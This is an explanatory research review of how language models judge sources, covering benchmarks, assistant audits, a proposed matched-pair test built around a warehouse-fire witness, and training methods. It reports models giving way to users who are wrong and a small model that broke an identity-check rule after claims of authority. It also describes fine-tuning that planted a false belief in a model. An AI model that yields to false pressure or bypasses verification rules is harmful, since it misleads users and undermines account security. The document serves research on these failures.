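| Think step by step | Two measures of how models handle true and false claims improved |

Rating the site first roughly tripled source discernment from its overall level of 0.03, but left it close to zero. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores, so the models knew something about the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues measured discernment against each model's own ratings, it was 0.46. The models were partly wrong about which sites were reliable, and they also failed to apply the views they had just stated.

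The models may also have scored low because they took statements like "This website said the answer is 40" as hearsay from the user and discounted them all equally, which would be sensible. To test this, the experimenters told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini either that they had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer, or that the claim was a search result. In GPT-4.1 Mini, source discernment went from 0.029 to 0.037 with the verified version and 0.034 with the search result. In GPT-5 Mini, it went from 0.023 to 0.014 and 0.002, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, so discounting hearsay doesn't seem to explain the low scores, at least in these two small models.

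The newest of the 13 models in this study, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so all of them are old by December 2026. Some of the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues compared as "newer" were new only relative to the older ones.

### When the only source is a bad one

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked whether models could ignore documents that deserve no weight. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had GPT-4o write about each in the style of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, an internet forum, a piece of fan fiction or an unsigned conspiracy document. In one story, a character remembers reading that an agency has a budget of $9.5 billion. They instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to admit when they were not confident in an answer.

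| What the model had | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question that only a fan-fiction story answered | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| A question that the story and an encyclopedia answered differently | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| A summary to write from the story and an encyclopedia | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

The figures are error rates. When an encyclopedia contradicted the story, o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia, but when the story was all it had, it repeated the story's number almost every time. A model that can choose the better of two sources may still rely on a bad one when it has no other. An assistant whose search finds only the columnist needs to be able to decline to rely on a bad source.

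Models could also identify a source as bad and still use it later. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary, giving the programme's full name.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested the models on real news, in case the invented documents had given misleading results. They took 413 pairs of articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 20% on the invented documents to 29% on the real articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9% to 24%, partly because it often declined to answer. When asked to explain one refusal, about the colour of former US secretary of state Colin Powell's shirt, it replied that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but the documents conflicted.

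Some of these errors would be reasonable answers in practice. The test marks a model wrong for giving both figures, though an assistant could honestly report both and say where each came from. The fan-fiction errors would not be reasonable, because the model stated a made-up figure as an answer. The models tested are also old, and reasoning helped enough when sources conflicted that newer ones may well do better.

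### Users who insist

Users are sources too, and unlike websites, they can keep arguing. An assistant can err by rejecting a correction from a user who witnessed what happened, or by giving way to a user who is wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured both errors together in *Correction or Manipulation?*.

The researchers asked seven models questions in law, health, science and mathematics, and kept those that a model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or named a textbook, but gave no reasons.

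The analysis uses the hit rate and false alarm rate from hearing tests. A hit is giving way to a user who is right, and a false alarm is giving way to one who is wrong. Sensitivity measures the distance between the two:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A model that accepted corrections from 80% of users who were right and 20% of users who were wrong would have a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. A model that accepted corrections from 80% of both groups would accept just as many valid corrections, but its d′ would be 0.

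GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a user who was wrong in at most 25% of conversations. Depending on the kind of pressure, DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 55 to 97% and Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, in 96 to 100%.

Five of the seven models were more likely to give way when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. Naming a textbook also made DeepSeek-V3.2 and all three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This is odd because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that knew the standard textbooks could have used the names to do better. The user never said what the book contained, and the models couldn't open it. More forceful wording made little difference, and it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

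Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents, which could change a user's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including Llama, which had earlier abandoned nearly all of its correct answers. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke it 58 times, 45 of them after a claim of authority. For the other models, following a firm rule with a clear check was apparently easier than judging how far to trust a user's claim.

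An instruction to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination mostly made models less likely to change their answers. When users claimed authority, the share of wrong users Llama gave way to fell from 97% to 11%, but the share of right users also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave way less to both groups, and its d′, which measures how well it told right users from wrong ones, did not improve. Only Llama's did, partly because it had agreed with almost everyone before the instruction. Pradhan and Goley's checklist for statistics similarly made models doubt sound evidence as well as bad.

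The users in this experiment claimed knowledge and credentials, not presence at an event. Saying "I'm a government regulator" does little to support an answer to a mathematics question, but "I was at the gate" could matter a great deal to a question about the fire. A model trained only to resist claims of knowledge and credentials might also learn to resist claims of having been present.

### Who a news article quotes, and why

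To judge what a source in a news story could have observed, a model has to find each source and notice how the reporter says that person is connected to the event. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested this on 43 published articles. Trained students at Santa Clara University had marked 645 sourced statements in them. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name, title and "source justification", the text explaining why the reporter included the source. This might be the person's experience, their stake in the matter or an event they witnessed.

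| Element | Lowest of 13 models | Highest of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the sourced statement | 62% | 84% |
| Type of source | 88% | 93% |
| Name | 80% | 90% |
| Title | 80% | 89% |
| Source justification | 28% | 56% |

Models were good at labelling who a source was but poor at finding text that might explain how the source would know. They did better when the explanation was next to the source's name, as in a clause saying that an organisation studies the issue, but it can appear anywhere in an article. In the warehouse story, a model with this weakness might label the spokesperson correctly but miss the sentence that gives her arrival time.

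Some statements also have no named source to label. One article reported, "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests", and three of the models missed this statement entirely. Vincent and colleagues note that such omissions could leave out people with direct experience but no official position.

The students found a justification for only about half of the 645 statements, and in 171 cases the article gave neither a title nor a justification. An assistant that asks how each source could know will therefore have to answer "unknown" fairly often, even if it reads perfectly and the articles come from award-winning newspapers. All 17 statements from anonymous sources did have a justification, as newsroom rules would lead one to expect.

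The low scores for justification call for some caution. The category is broader than vantage because it also includes a person's stake in a story. The researchers switched reasoning off, which may have lowered scores most on the element that requires connecting distant passages. The models were current up to December 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet among the newest, so a year later they too are old.

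### What broadcasters found in assistants' answers

The tests described so far ran models under conditions the researchers chose. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC instead examined what ordinary assistants told people about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, in mid-2025.

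They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports sourcing problems in 31% of answers, and EBU (2025) reports major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

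The EBU was still citing these results as its latest in July 2026. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the study regularly. The October 2025 results showed some improvement on a BBC study from February 2025, and the companies have since replaced their models, so the percentages probably don't describe today's assistants.

The types of mistake may persist even as the percentages change. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the broadcasters published with the study, lists fourteen kinds of sourcing failure. For example, an assistant may cite a page that does not contain the claim, rely on partisan sources inappropriately, or credit an article to the outlet that republished it. The last mistake hides which newsroom did the reporting, which makes it harder to judge what the source could have observed. An EBU manager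 quoted by Advanced Television similarly complained that AI companies make bylines invisible to audiences.

In the toolkit, presenting opinion as fact is a separate failure. An assistant fails if it does not make clear whether a statement is fact or somebody's opinion, or if it attributes an opinion wrongly. An assistant that repeated the columnist's charge of carelessness in its own voice would therefore fail. But it could repeat the spokesperson's claim that the fire came first without failing, because she states it as a fact and the standard does not test whether she could know it to be true.

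In two of the toolkit's examples, assistants misjudge what a source was able to report. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

In the other example, Copilot said that Sweden had not yet joined NATO and cited a 2023 story from CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster. Sweden joined in 2024. Checking the publisher's reputation or the citation would not have caught the mistake, because CBC is reputable and Copilot cited the story accurately. Copilot needed to notice that a story from 2023 could not report what happened the following year.

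## Building cases that change only what the source could observe

Nobody can tell from Copilot's answer about Sweden whether it overlooked the date of the CBC story or found nothing newer. To test whether a model considers a source's access, a developer needs matched pairs of cases that differ only in the source's chance to observe the event. No existing benchmark has such pairs, so the design described here is a proposal, though parts of it come from experiments on a related ability.

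### Can models tell who perceived what?

Psychologists call the ability to track what other people know and believe "theory of mind". If a model can't work out from a story who heard a bang, it can't pass a test of whether it gives that person's account more weight, so evaluators have to check this ability first.

Strong models easily pass the simplest tests. In one, a character leaves an object in a container and somebody moves it to another while she is away. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 and human adults estimated how likely she was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where she had left the object. The adults did worse because knowing where the object really was made them think she was more likely to look there.

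Models still make some mistakes on harder tests. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report that GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the belief questions correctly on one benchmark and about 90% on another, where people scored 99%. It scored 87% on a third, Hi-ToM, which includes questions about what one character thinks another believes. Its Hi-ToM score rose to 100% when Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, had it rebuild the story from each character's viewpoint in turn.

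Models do less well when they have to label a whole story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to mark whether each piece of information was private, shared or public. Their accuracy ranged from 56 to 75%, with GPT-5 at 67%. GPT-5 did better, at 83%, when identifying how a character had acquired a belief, for example by seeing something or being told. Another model generated the reference labels, so some of these errors may just be differences between two models' labels.

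The larger problem is getting models to use what they can work out. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories, such as one in which Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. GPT-5 correctly answered whether the character knew about the problem 98.5% of the time, but it correctly predicted what the character would do next only 64.4% of the time. When told what the character did, it correctly judged whether that was reasonable only 40% of the time.

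In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in longer stories. In one, a man's dog finds an injured person in the bushes, out of the man's sight. A model asked what the man will do next should choose "look for the dog" over "call an ambulance". GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 61% of such stories and Claude Opus 4.5 in 69%, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 92%, though only two took the test. The researchers also asked models to spot stories in which a character acts on something he couldn't have known. This is close to noticing that a spokesperson who arrived at nine can't know what happened at 2:10. The best model was right 68% of the time and people 76%.

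More recent models seem to have closed much of this gap. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play a character who could not hear or understand a conversation that was written out in the model's instructions. A companion then asked the character what had been said. Eleven open models usually revealed it, although most of them, when asked separately, correctly answered that the character could not have heard it. Six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answered that separate question correctly at least 96% of the time, and five of them rarely revealed anything.

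The strongest models can therefore usually tell who perceived an event, so a low score on the proposed test would be informative. These experiments don't show whether the models also adjust how much they believe a source, because none asked them to weigh a character's word as evidence.

### Writing a pair

Each case starts with a short scene that gives places and times.

> A warehouse caught fire at 2:10 a.m. Peter Holm, a guard, had clocked in at the gate at 1:50 a.m. He was still there at seven, when an inspector asked him for a written statement. He had not discussed the fire with anyone. He wrote, "There was a bang, then flames."

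In the other version, Holm clocks in at 5:50 a.m. (and "had clocked in" becomes "clocked in"). Everything else stays the same, including his name, job, wording and track record, the length of the scene, and the place of his statement in it. The model then has to estimate how likely it is that an explosion came before the fire.

The scene never says whether Holm heard the bang, because the model should have to infer that. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, inserted phrases like "Liam does not know that" into stories and found that models, all of them now old, became much better at questions about false beliefs. Gu and colleagues banned words such as "see" and "notice" from their stories to avoid giving models this kind of help. Holm's statement also leaves out "I heard", because that would be a lie in the second version, and the pair would then test how models treat liars as well as how they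 treat absent sources.

Without the sentence about not discussing the fire, the Holm who arrived at 5:50 might have learned about the bang from a colleague, and a model would be right to give him some credit. *CogRSI* (2026), a method for prompting models to reason about stories, has a useful rule for catching this problem. It treats a character as knowing about an event only if, in the story, they saw it happen, heard about it from someone or could infer it from their own actions. The writer of a pair should check both versions for all three routes.

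To give each version a correct answer, the prompt also states some rates, in the same words both times:

- One in five fires like this begins with an explosion.
- People at the gate report a bang in 90% of fires that began with an explosion and in 10% of other fires.
- People who were elsewhere report a bang half the time, whether or not there was an explosion.

The right answer under the earlier formula is 0.69 if Holm was at the gate and 0.20 if he was not. The model has to compare two times to work out which rate applies to him.

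Stating the rates hints that being at the gate matters, and such a hint can help a model a lot. When Yang and colleagues told models to pay attention to what each character knew, accuracy on the next-action questions rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Developers should therefore also run every pair without the rates, which an assistant reading the news will never have. There is then no exact answer, but Holm's arrival time should still make a clear difference.

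Some models may react to any change in the text. A third version can measure this by moving Holm's arrival from 1:50 to 1:40, which shouldn't affect the answer. If a model's estimate moves by 6 points in that version and 8 points when he arrives at 5:50, almost none of the 8 points has to do with access.

A test needs more than one scenario. The names should rotate so that a model's preference for one name cancels out. Guan (2026) did this in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* by swapping which of two invented village forecasters had the better record. The reason the source missed the event should vary too. A source might have been behind a wall, unable to understand the language, looking at a sealed box or locked out of an account. Gu and colleagues used ten kinds of hidden information and found that the same model could do well on one and badly on another.

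Developers should also test more than one prompt layout. In Zhang's role-playing test, one open model's score for revealing speech its character had not heard rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 points when several features changed together. A developer who tested only one layout might conclude that a model respects the limits on what a character could observe when it does so only in that layout.

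A language model can draft the scenes, but people need to check them. Gu and colleagues kept only the 1,147 of 3,600 stories that three trained annotators all judged valid. In Yang and colleagues' work, annotators had to repair about 40% of the cases. For the warehouse pairs, checkers should read one version at a time and say whether the source could have observed the event. If they disagree, the scene is ambiguous and a model shouldn't lose marks for misreading it.

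### Cases that catch crude rules

A model could do well on these pairs by learning to believe everyone who was present and dismiss everyone else. That rule would fail on real questions, so the test needs cases where it gives the wrong answer. The figures below use the rates from the earlier calculations, and the prompt would state those rates.

| Case | Crude rule it catches | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
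| The guard was at the gate and says there was no bang, but the investigator concludes from the wreck that there was an explosion | A witness always outranks an investigator | 0.32 |
| The spokesperson has been told what happened and admits there was an explosion | Ignore anyone with an interest | 0.71 |
| The guard writes "I was at the gate and heard it", but he clocked in at 5:50 | Believe anyone who claims to have been there | 0.20 |
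| A newspaper that relays statements correctly nine times in ten reports the guard's account | Ignore secondhand reports | 0.53 |
| A columnist argues from alarm times that nobody disputes | Ignore commentators | The same as if the investigator had written it |
| The guard was at the gate and says there was no bang | Lower the estimate whenever the source was absent | 0.03, or 0.20 if he was absent |

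In the first case, the guard's denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and the investigator's finding has one of 17. Their product is 1.9, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.32. A model that always sided with the witness would go below 0.20. The scene has to make clear that the investigator had not read the guard's statement, so that the two reports are independent.

The case in which the source falsely says "I was there" needs a matching case in which the same sentence is true and the right answer is 0.69. Otherwise a model could score well by distrusting everyone who says they were present, which would hurt honest witnesses most.

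Suppose a sensor recorded the window breaking at 2:10 and the smoke alarm went off at 2:12. The columnist argues that the glass broke before the smoke reached the alarm. Anyone can check this argument, so changing the byline should not change the model's rating of it. This is the only control in which the ideal difference between versions is zero.

The last row reverses the direction of the main test. If the guard says there was no bang, an explosion should be rated *more* likely when he was absent than when he was well placed to hear it. A model that has only learned to give lower probabilities for absent sources will get this backwards.

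Developers should report each control separately, since an average can hide opposite faults. When Yang and colleagues asked models to sort sound stories from flawed ones, GPT-4o accepted 92% of the sound stories but caught only 10% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 28% and caught 86%. Their overall scores were close, at 51% and 57%, even though GPT-4o accepted nearly all the stories and Gemini 3 Pro rejected most of them.

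### Scoring the estimates

The main score is the gap between a model's two answers, compared with the ideal gap of 49 points.

| Model's behaviour | Holm arrived at 1:50 | Holm arrived at 5:50 | Gap | Share of the ideal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.69 | 0.20 | 49 points | 100% |
| Believes almost anyone | 0.60 | 0.52 | 8 points | 16% |
| Sceptical of everyone | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 points | 10% |
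| Treats absence as evidence against the claim | 0.69 | 0.05 | 64 points | 131% |

The second and third models have similar gaps but need opposite corrections. One is about right on the witness but trusts the absent man far too much. The other is exactly right about the absent man but gives the witness's good testimony too little weight. The last model's gap is larger than the ideal because it lowers its estimate after a report from someone who could not know, when it should have stayed at 0.20. A developer who rewarded large gaps would encourage that mistake, so the two answers should be published along with the gap.

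Each scene also needs a version with no statement from Holm. Guan included a similar condition, in which nobody endorsed the claim, to measure the probability models gave it beforehand. This matters most when the prompt doesn't state the rates. If a model already estimates that half of all warehouse fires begin with an explosion, an answer of 0.50 for the absent guard is correct given that estimate.

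The starting probability shouldn't be too close to 0 or 1. Guan found that models rated claims about spirits between 0 and 7 out of 100 before anyone endorsed them, which left little room for a less reliable source to lower the rating. He had planned to use only claims that started between 20 and 80, which is a sensible range for fires too.

A simpler measure is the switch rate, the share of pairs in which the model's probability of an explosion is above one half when Holm was at the gate but not when he was elsewhere. An ideal model would switch every time, because its probabilities would be 0.69 and 0.20. If a model switches in about half of 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about 5 points. So 400 pairs are enough to distinguish a model that switches half the time from one that hardly ever does, but not to rank two models that are 3 points apart.

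The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Four hundred pairs made by putting new names into twenty scenes would give much less information than four hundred independent pairs. Zhang accounted for this in the role-playing test by calculating the margins from the 96 underlying scenes rather than their 288 translated versions.

Finally, the developer should ask in a separate conversation whether Holm could have heard a bang at 2:10. Zhang and colleagues separated identification from choice this way in their tests of track records. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) recommends reporting the two results separately. In its tests on the SimpleToM stories, the three small models were 21 to 72 points better at recognising what a character knew than at applying it.

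The separate question about whether Holm was present shows what needs fixing. A model that gets it wrong has misread the scene. If the model answers correctly but barely changes its estimate, it understood that Holm was absent and believed him anyway, so teaching it to read timetables would not help.

### Scoring written answers

Most users will ask an assistant what happened, not for a probability, and will get a paragraph in reply. The test should therefore also collect ordinary answers to "Was there an explosion before the fire?" and score them on two points.

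One criterion is whether the answer says who observed what. In the first version of the case, an assistant might write that a guard who had been at the gate since 1:50 reported a bang before the flames. In the second, it should mention that he arrived more than three hours after the fire began. An answer that calls him "a guard at the warehouse" both times is accurate but doesn't say whether he was there when the fire began.

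The other is whether the answer's confidence follows from this. A scorer who sees the answer but not the scene can estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the answer suggests an explosion is. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives a gap like the one for numerical answers. Hiding the scene stops the scorer from filling in what the assistant should have written.

An answer can do well on one score and badly on the other. An assistant might write, "The guard arrived at 5:50 and reports that a bang came first, so an explosion probably started the fire." It reports his arrival time correctly but ignores it when drawing the conclusion. Zhang quotes a similar failure from the role-playing test, in which a character complains that he can't understand a word of a conversation and then mentions the parking lot it was about. The opposite fault is an answer that becomes suitably doubtful without explaining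 why. This is less misleading, but a user who knows that the clock-in record is wrong would have no chance to correct it.

Scoring thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow, so developers will probably use another model as the judge. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge of the same written output, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Comparing the two versions of a scene partly guards against this, because a judge that inflates both scores equally won't change the gap between them. But the judge can still distort the score for saying who observed what, so people should mark a sample of the answers themselves.

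Checking for simple facts may not require a model. Zhang used a program that looked for a fixed list of places and objects, and its results matched those of human annotators on 773 of 782 replies. A similar program could check whether an answer mentions Holm's arrival time, but a reader would still have to judge whether the assistant drew the right conclusion from it.

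## Training a model to use vantage

A developer whose model fails the matched pairs can try a written instruction first, since that takes almost no work. But some instructions made models doubt good sources along with bad ones, and the most successful came with every relevant fact already extracted. The developer can instead change the model itself, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

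None of the experiments described here taught a model to consider whether a source could have observed something. They taught related habits, such as ignoring copies or using reliability labels, but they still give a developer some idea of what works and what can go wrong.

### What a model picks up from its training text

A model might learn which sources to believe before anyone tries to teach it, because some kinds of document help it predict others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with invented sources. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a fairly small model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one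 of two meaningless strings of letters. One string marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that never did.

A second stage trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no answers to check them against. When the experimenters asked about these aliases, the model relied more on definitions that began with the string that had been reliable before. The second stage didn't reward the model for this, so the experimenters called it implicit meta-learning.

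The effect was small but statistically significant. It grew with model size and shrank when the strings were less reliable. When the experimenters asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions that began with a brand-new string than on those that began with the reliable one, which is hard to explain.

The experiment suggested that a model trained on the web might learn to absorb more from an encyclopedia than from a message board. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in realistic documents. They had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook pages and other documents supporting one false claim, for example that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After fine-tuning on the documents, Llama 3.3 70B usually adopted the claim and often defended it in argument.

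The experimenters then varied whether the documents attributed the claims to real, respected people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody by name. The model adopted the false claim about equally in all three versions. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the belief on some tests, but that edit also made the documents more generic. The belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and fitted the same background story.

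Both findings can be right. In the 2023 experiment, the string perfectly predicted which definitions would agree with the answers, and the training data showed this for thousands of aliases. In the cake experiment, all the documents agreed, so the names in them had no predictive value. A model may therefore learn to use a sign of reliability that has helped it predict other text, but impressive names alone had no such effect.

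Forty rewrites of the night guard's quotation agree with one another and state the explosion plainly, as the cake documents did with their claims, and those features made the cake documents effective. Variety may make the rewrites more effective still. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but the model used the claim much more in related reasoning, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

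A developer could try to counter this by tagging training text according to what its writers had observed. But one document can contain claims made from several vantages, so tagging whole documents would only teach the model about each document's reputation. Tagging every claim in a large part of the web would be very expensive, so it is more practical to act in the later stages of training.

### Learning to use a label

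An early attempt at fine-tuning gave the model a ready-made judgement about each source. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as high, medium or low in credibility and found that the models of the time made little use of the labels. They therefore built about 15,000 training examples, giving GPT-3.5 the correct answer for each one and having it write an explanation that took the labels into account.

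One test used quiz questions about the news and mixed fake articles in with real ones. Mistral-7B scored 0.20 with only the documents and 0.32 when the prompt included the labels. A version fine-tuned on the examples scored 0.61.

That is a large improvement, but the model had learned to follow labels that someone else had assigned. In the news test, the experimenters rated fake articles low for source reliability and real ones high, which accounts for much of the improvement. In the training examples, a program had assigned the "credibility" labels according to how well each document matched the question, not according to its source. Nobody will label the warehouse articles for an assistant, and a single label on the spokesperson's press release could not be accurate for both its claims about the stock and its claims about the order of events.

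### Ignoring repetition

Schuster and colleagues, whose models switched sides when they saw the same table twice, also tried to train the habit away. Schuster and colleagues took two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They left one copy, the teacher, unchanged and showed it two conflicting tables. The other copy, the student, saw the same conflict both with and without one of the tables repeated, and training pushed its answers towards the teacher's:

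**loss = 0.2 × (distance from teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (distance from teacher with repetition)**

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Here, each distance measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

The student model was trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested on government agencies and social media accounts, neither of which was used in training. Repeating a social media claim moved the model's preference by 33.2 points before training and 7.2 points afterwards. Repeating a claim with no source moved it by 45.9 points before training and about 9.6 afterwards. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government's table over the unsourced one.

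These figures also include the effect of an instruction to consider credibility, so they don't measure the effect of training alone. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their simple setting. Duplicates are harder to find in real news because rewrites of the same quotation are rarely identical.

The method also preserves the teacher's existing preferences. If the original model gives more weight to a press office's claims than to a guard's, the student will learn to do the same, even when the press office had a poor view of the event. A developer who wants to teach a model to use vantage needs a better standard than the original model's judgments.

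### Training towards the right probability

Probability theory can provide that standard. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu (2025) trained models to imitate a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and concluded that they could apply the skill in new domains. In the main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round it learns which flight the user preferred, and it has to work out how much the user cares about things like price and number of stops. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

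*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on the user's true choices with one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong. On new cases, the model trained on the recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, while the model trained on the true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 33%.

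This measure naturally favours the model that had copied the program. But that model was also better at recognising doubtful cases. Its uncertainty correlated with the program's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other model. When it didn't choose the program's top-ranked flight, it was also less likely to choose the lowest-ranked one.

The same reasoning applies to the fire. Suppose Peter Holm, the guard in the matched pairs, was at home at 2:10 but reports a bang anyway. One in five such fires begins with an explosion, so his report will be right a fifth of the time by luck. A model trained on what really happened needs many cases to learn that those matches mean nothing, while one trained on the calculated probability of an explosion, 0.20, has the correct target in every case.

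Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, used calculated answers to teach models about copied reports. Each invented case has a yes-or-no question about, for example, the position of a valve. The prompt gives a starting probability, a record of how often each source has been right and wrong, and a set of reports. Each report either contains a new measurement or cites the earlier report it repeats. Among the reports, only distinct measurements count toward the correct answer, so ten reports of the same measurement count once.

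Huang and colleagues assume that, before anyone has checked a source, every level of accuracy is equally likely. It follows that a single measurement from a source has this likelihood ratio:

**(times right + 1) / (times wrong + 1)**

A source that has been right seven times and wrong once gets 8 / 2 = 4. Dividing seven by one would give 7, but eight checks are too few to establish how accurate a source is, so the formula gives a more cautious estimate.

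The experimenters trained the model on the correct probability for each case and on relations between cases, which they expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds make it easy to state how much each new report should change a belief, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds.

| Change to the case | What should happen to the model's log-odds |
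|---|---|
| Someone relays a measurement that is already there | No change |
| A measurement about something irrelevant arrives | No change |
| A new, relevant measurement arrives | The same correct change, however many relays came before it |
| The same measurements appear in a different order | No change |

Their loss added up the errors of each kind:

**error on single cases + 4 × error on relays and irrelevant reports + 2 × error on new measurements + error on order**

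The researchers trained two small models, each with about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 4,000 sets of related cases. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models only on the correct probabilities for single cases.

| | Trained on single cases | Trained on relations too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4-mini: drift after eight relays | 1.11 | 0.12 |
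| Qwen3-4B: error in response to new measurements | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4-mini: error in response to new measurements | 0.75 | 0.41 |

All four rows are in log-odds, and the ideal is 0. A drift of 1.01 would move a belief from 50% to 73% even though nobody had observed anything new. A drift of 0.09 would move the same belief from 50% to 52%.

A model could achieve a low drift by ignoring every new report, so the experimenters tested whether Qwen3-4B could tell copies from new evidence. They compared reports with the same author and the same stated result, where one report passed on an old measurement and the other introduced a new one. When the model had trained only on single cases, the difference between its answers to the two reports was about 3% of what it should have been. When it had trained on relations too, the difference was about 78% of what it should have been. Training on relations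 had therefore made the model better at telling copies from new evidence, as well as harder to persuade.

The full method showed the model 13 versions of each case instead of 7, which may explain part of the gain. It also made the model's probabilities somewhat less accurate when the starting probabilities and track records were unlike those in training. More importantly, every prompt stated which reports were based on which other reports. A model reading about the warehouse would have to work that out first, and nobody has shown that this training would help it do so.

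Every source in these cases could observe what it measured. Vantage could be added as one more relation. If Holm reports a bang from the gate, the report has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should add ln 9, or about 2.20, to the log-odds. From anywhere else, the same report has a ratio of 1 and should add 0. If the model starts at log-odds of −1.39 (a probability of 0.20), the report from the gate raises them to 0.81 (a probability of 0.69), and the report from elsewhere leaves them unchanged. A developer would have to penalise errors on both reports, because penalising only belief in the absent guard would teach the model to ignore guards.

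### What to reward

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, while reinforcement learning lets it practise a whole task, including deciding what to search for and when to stop. What it learns from that practice depends on the reward. Giving a point for each correct verdict is the obvious choice, but it has a drawback.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, demonstrated this with tiny models that played a puzzle game. A key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in some games the lock has changed and only another tool will work. The models had learned from games played by a Bayesian player, so their choices closely followed the probability that the lock had changed. The researchers then rewarded the models for winning.

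| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Share choosing the other tool before rewards | Share after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Two | 57% | 56% | 77% |

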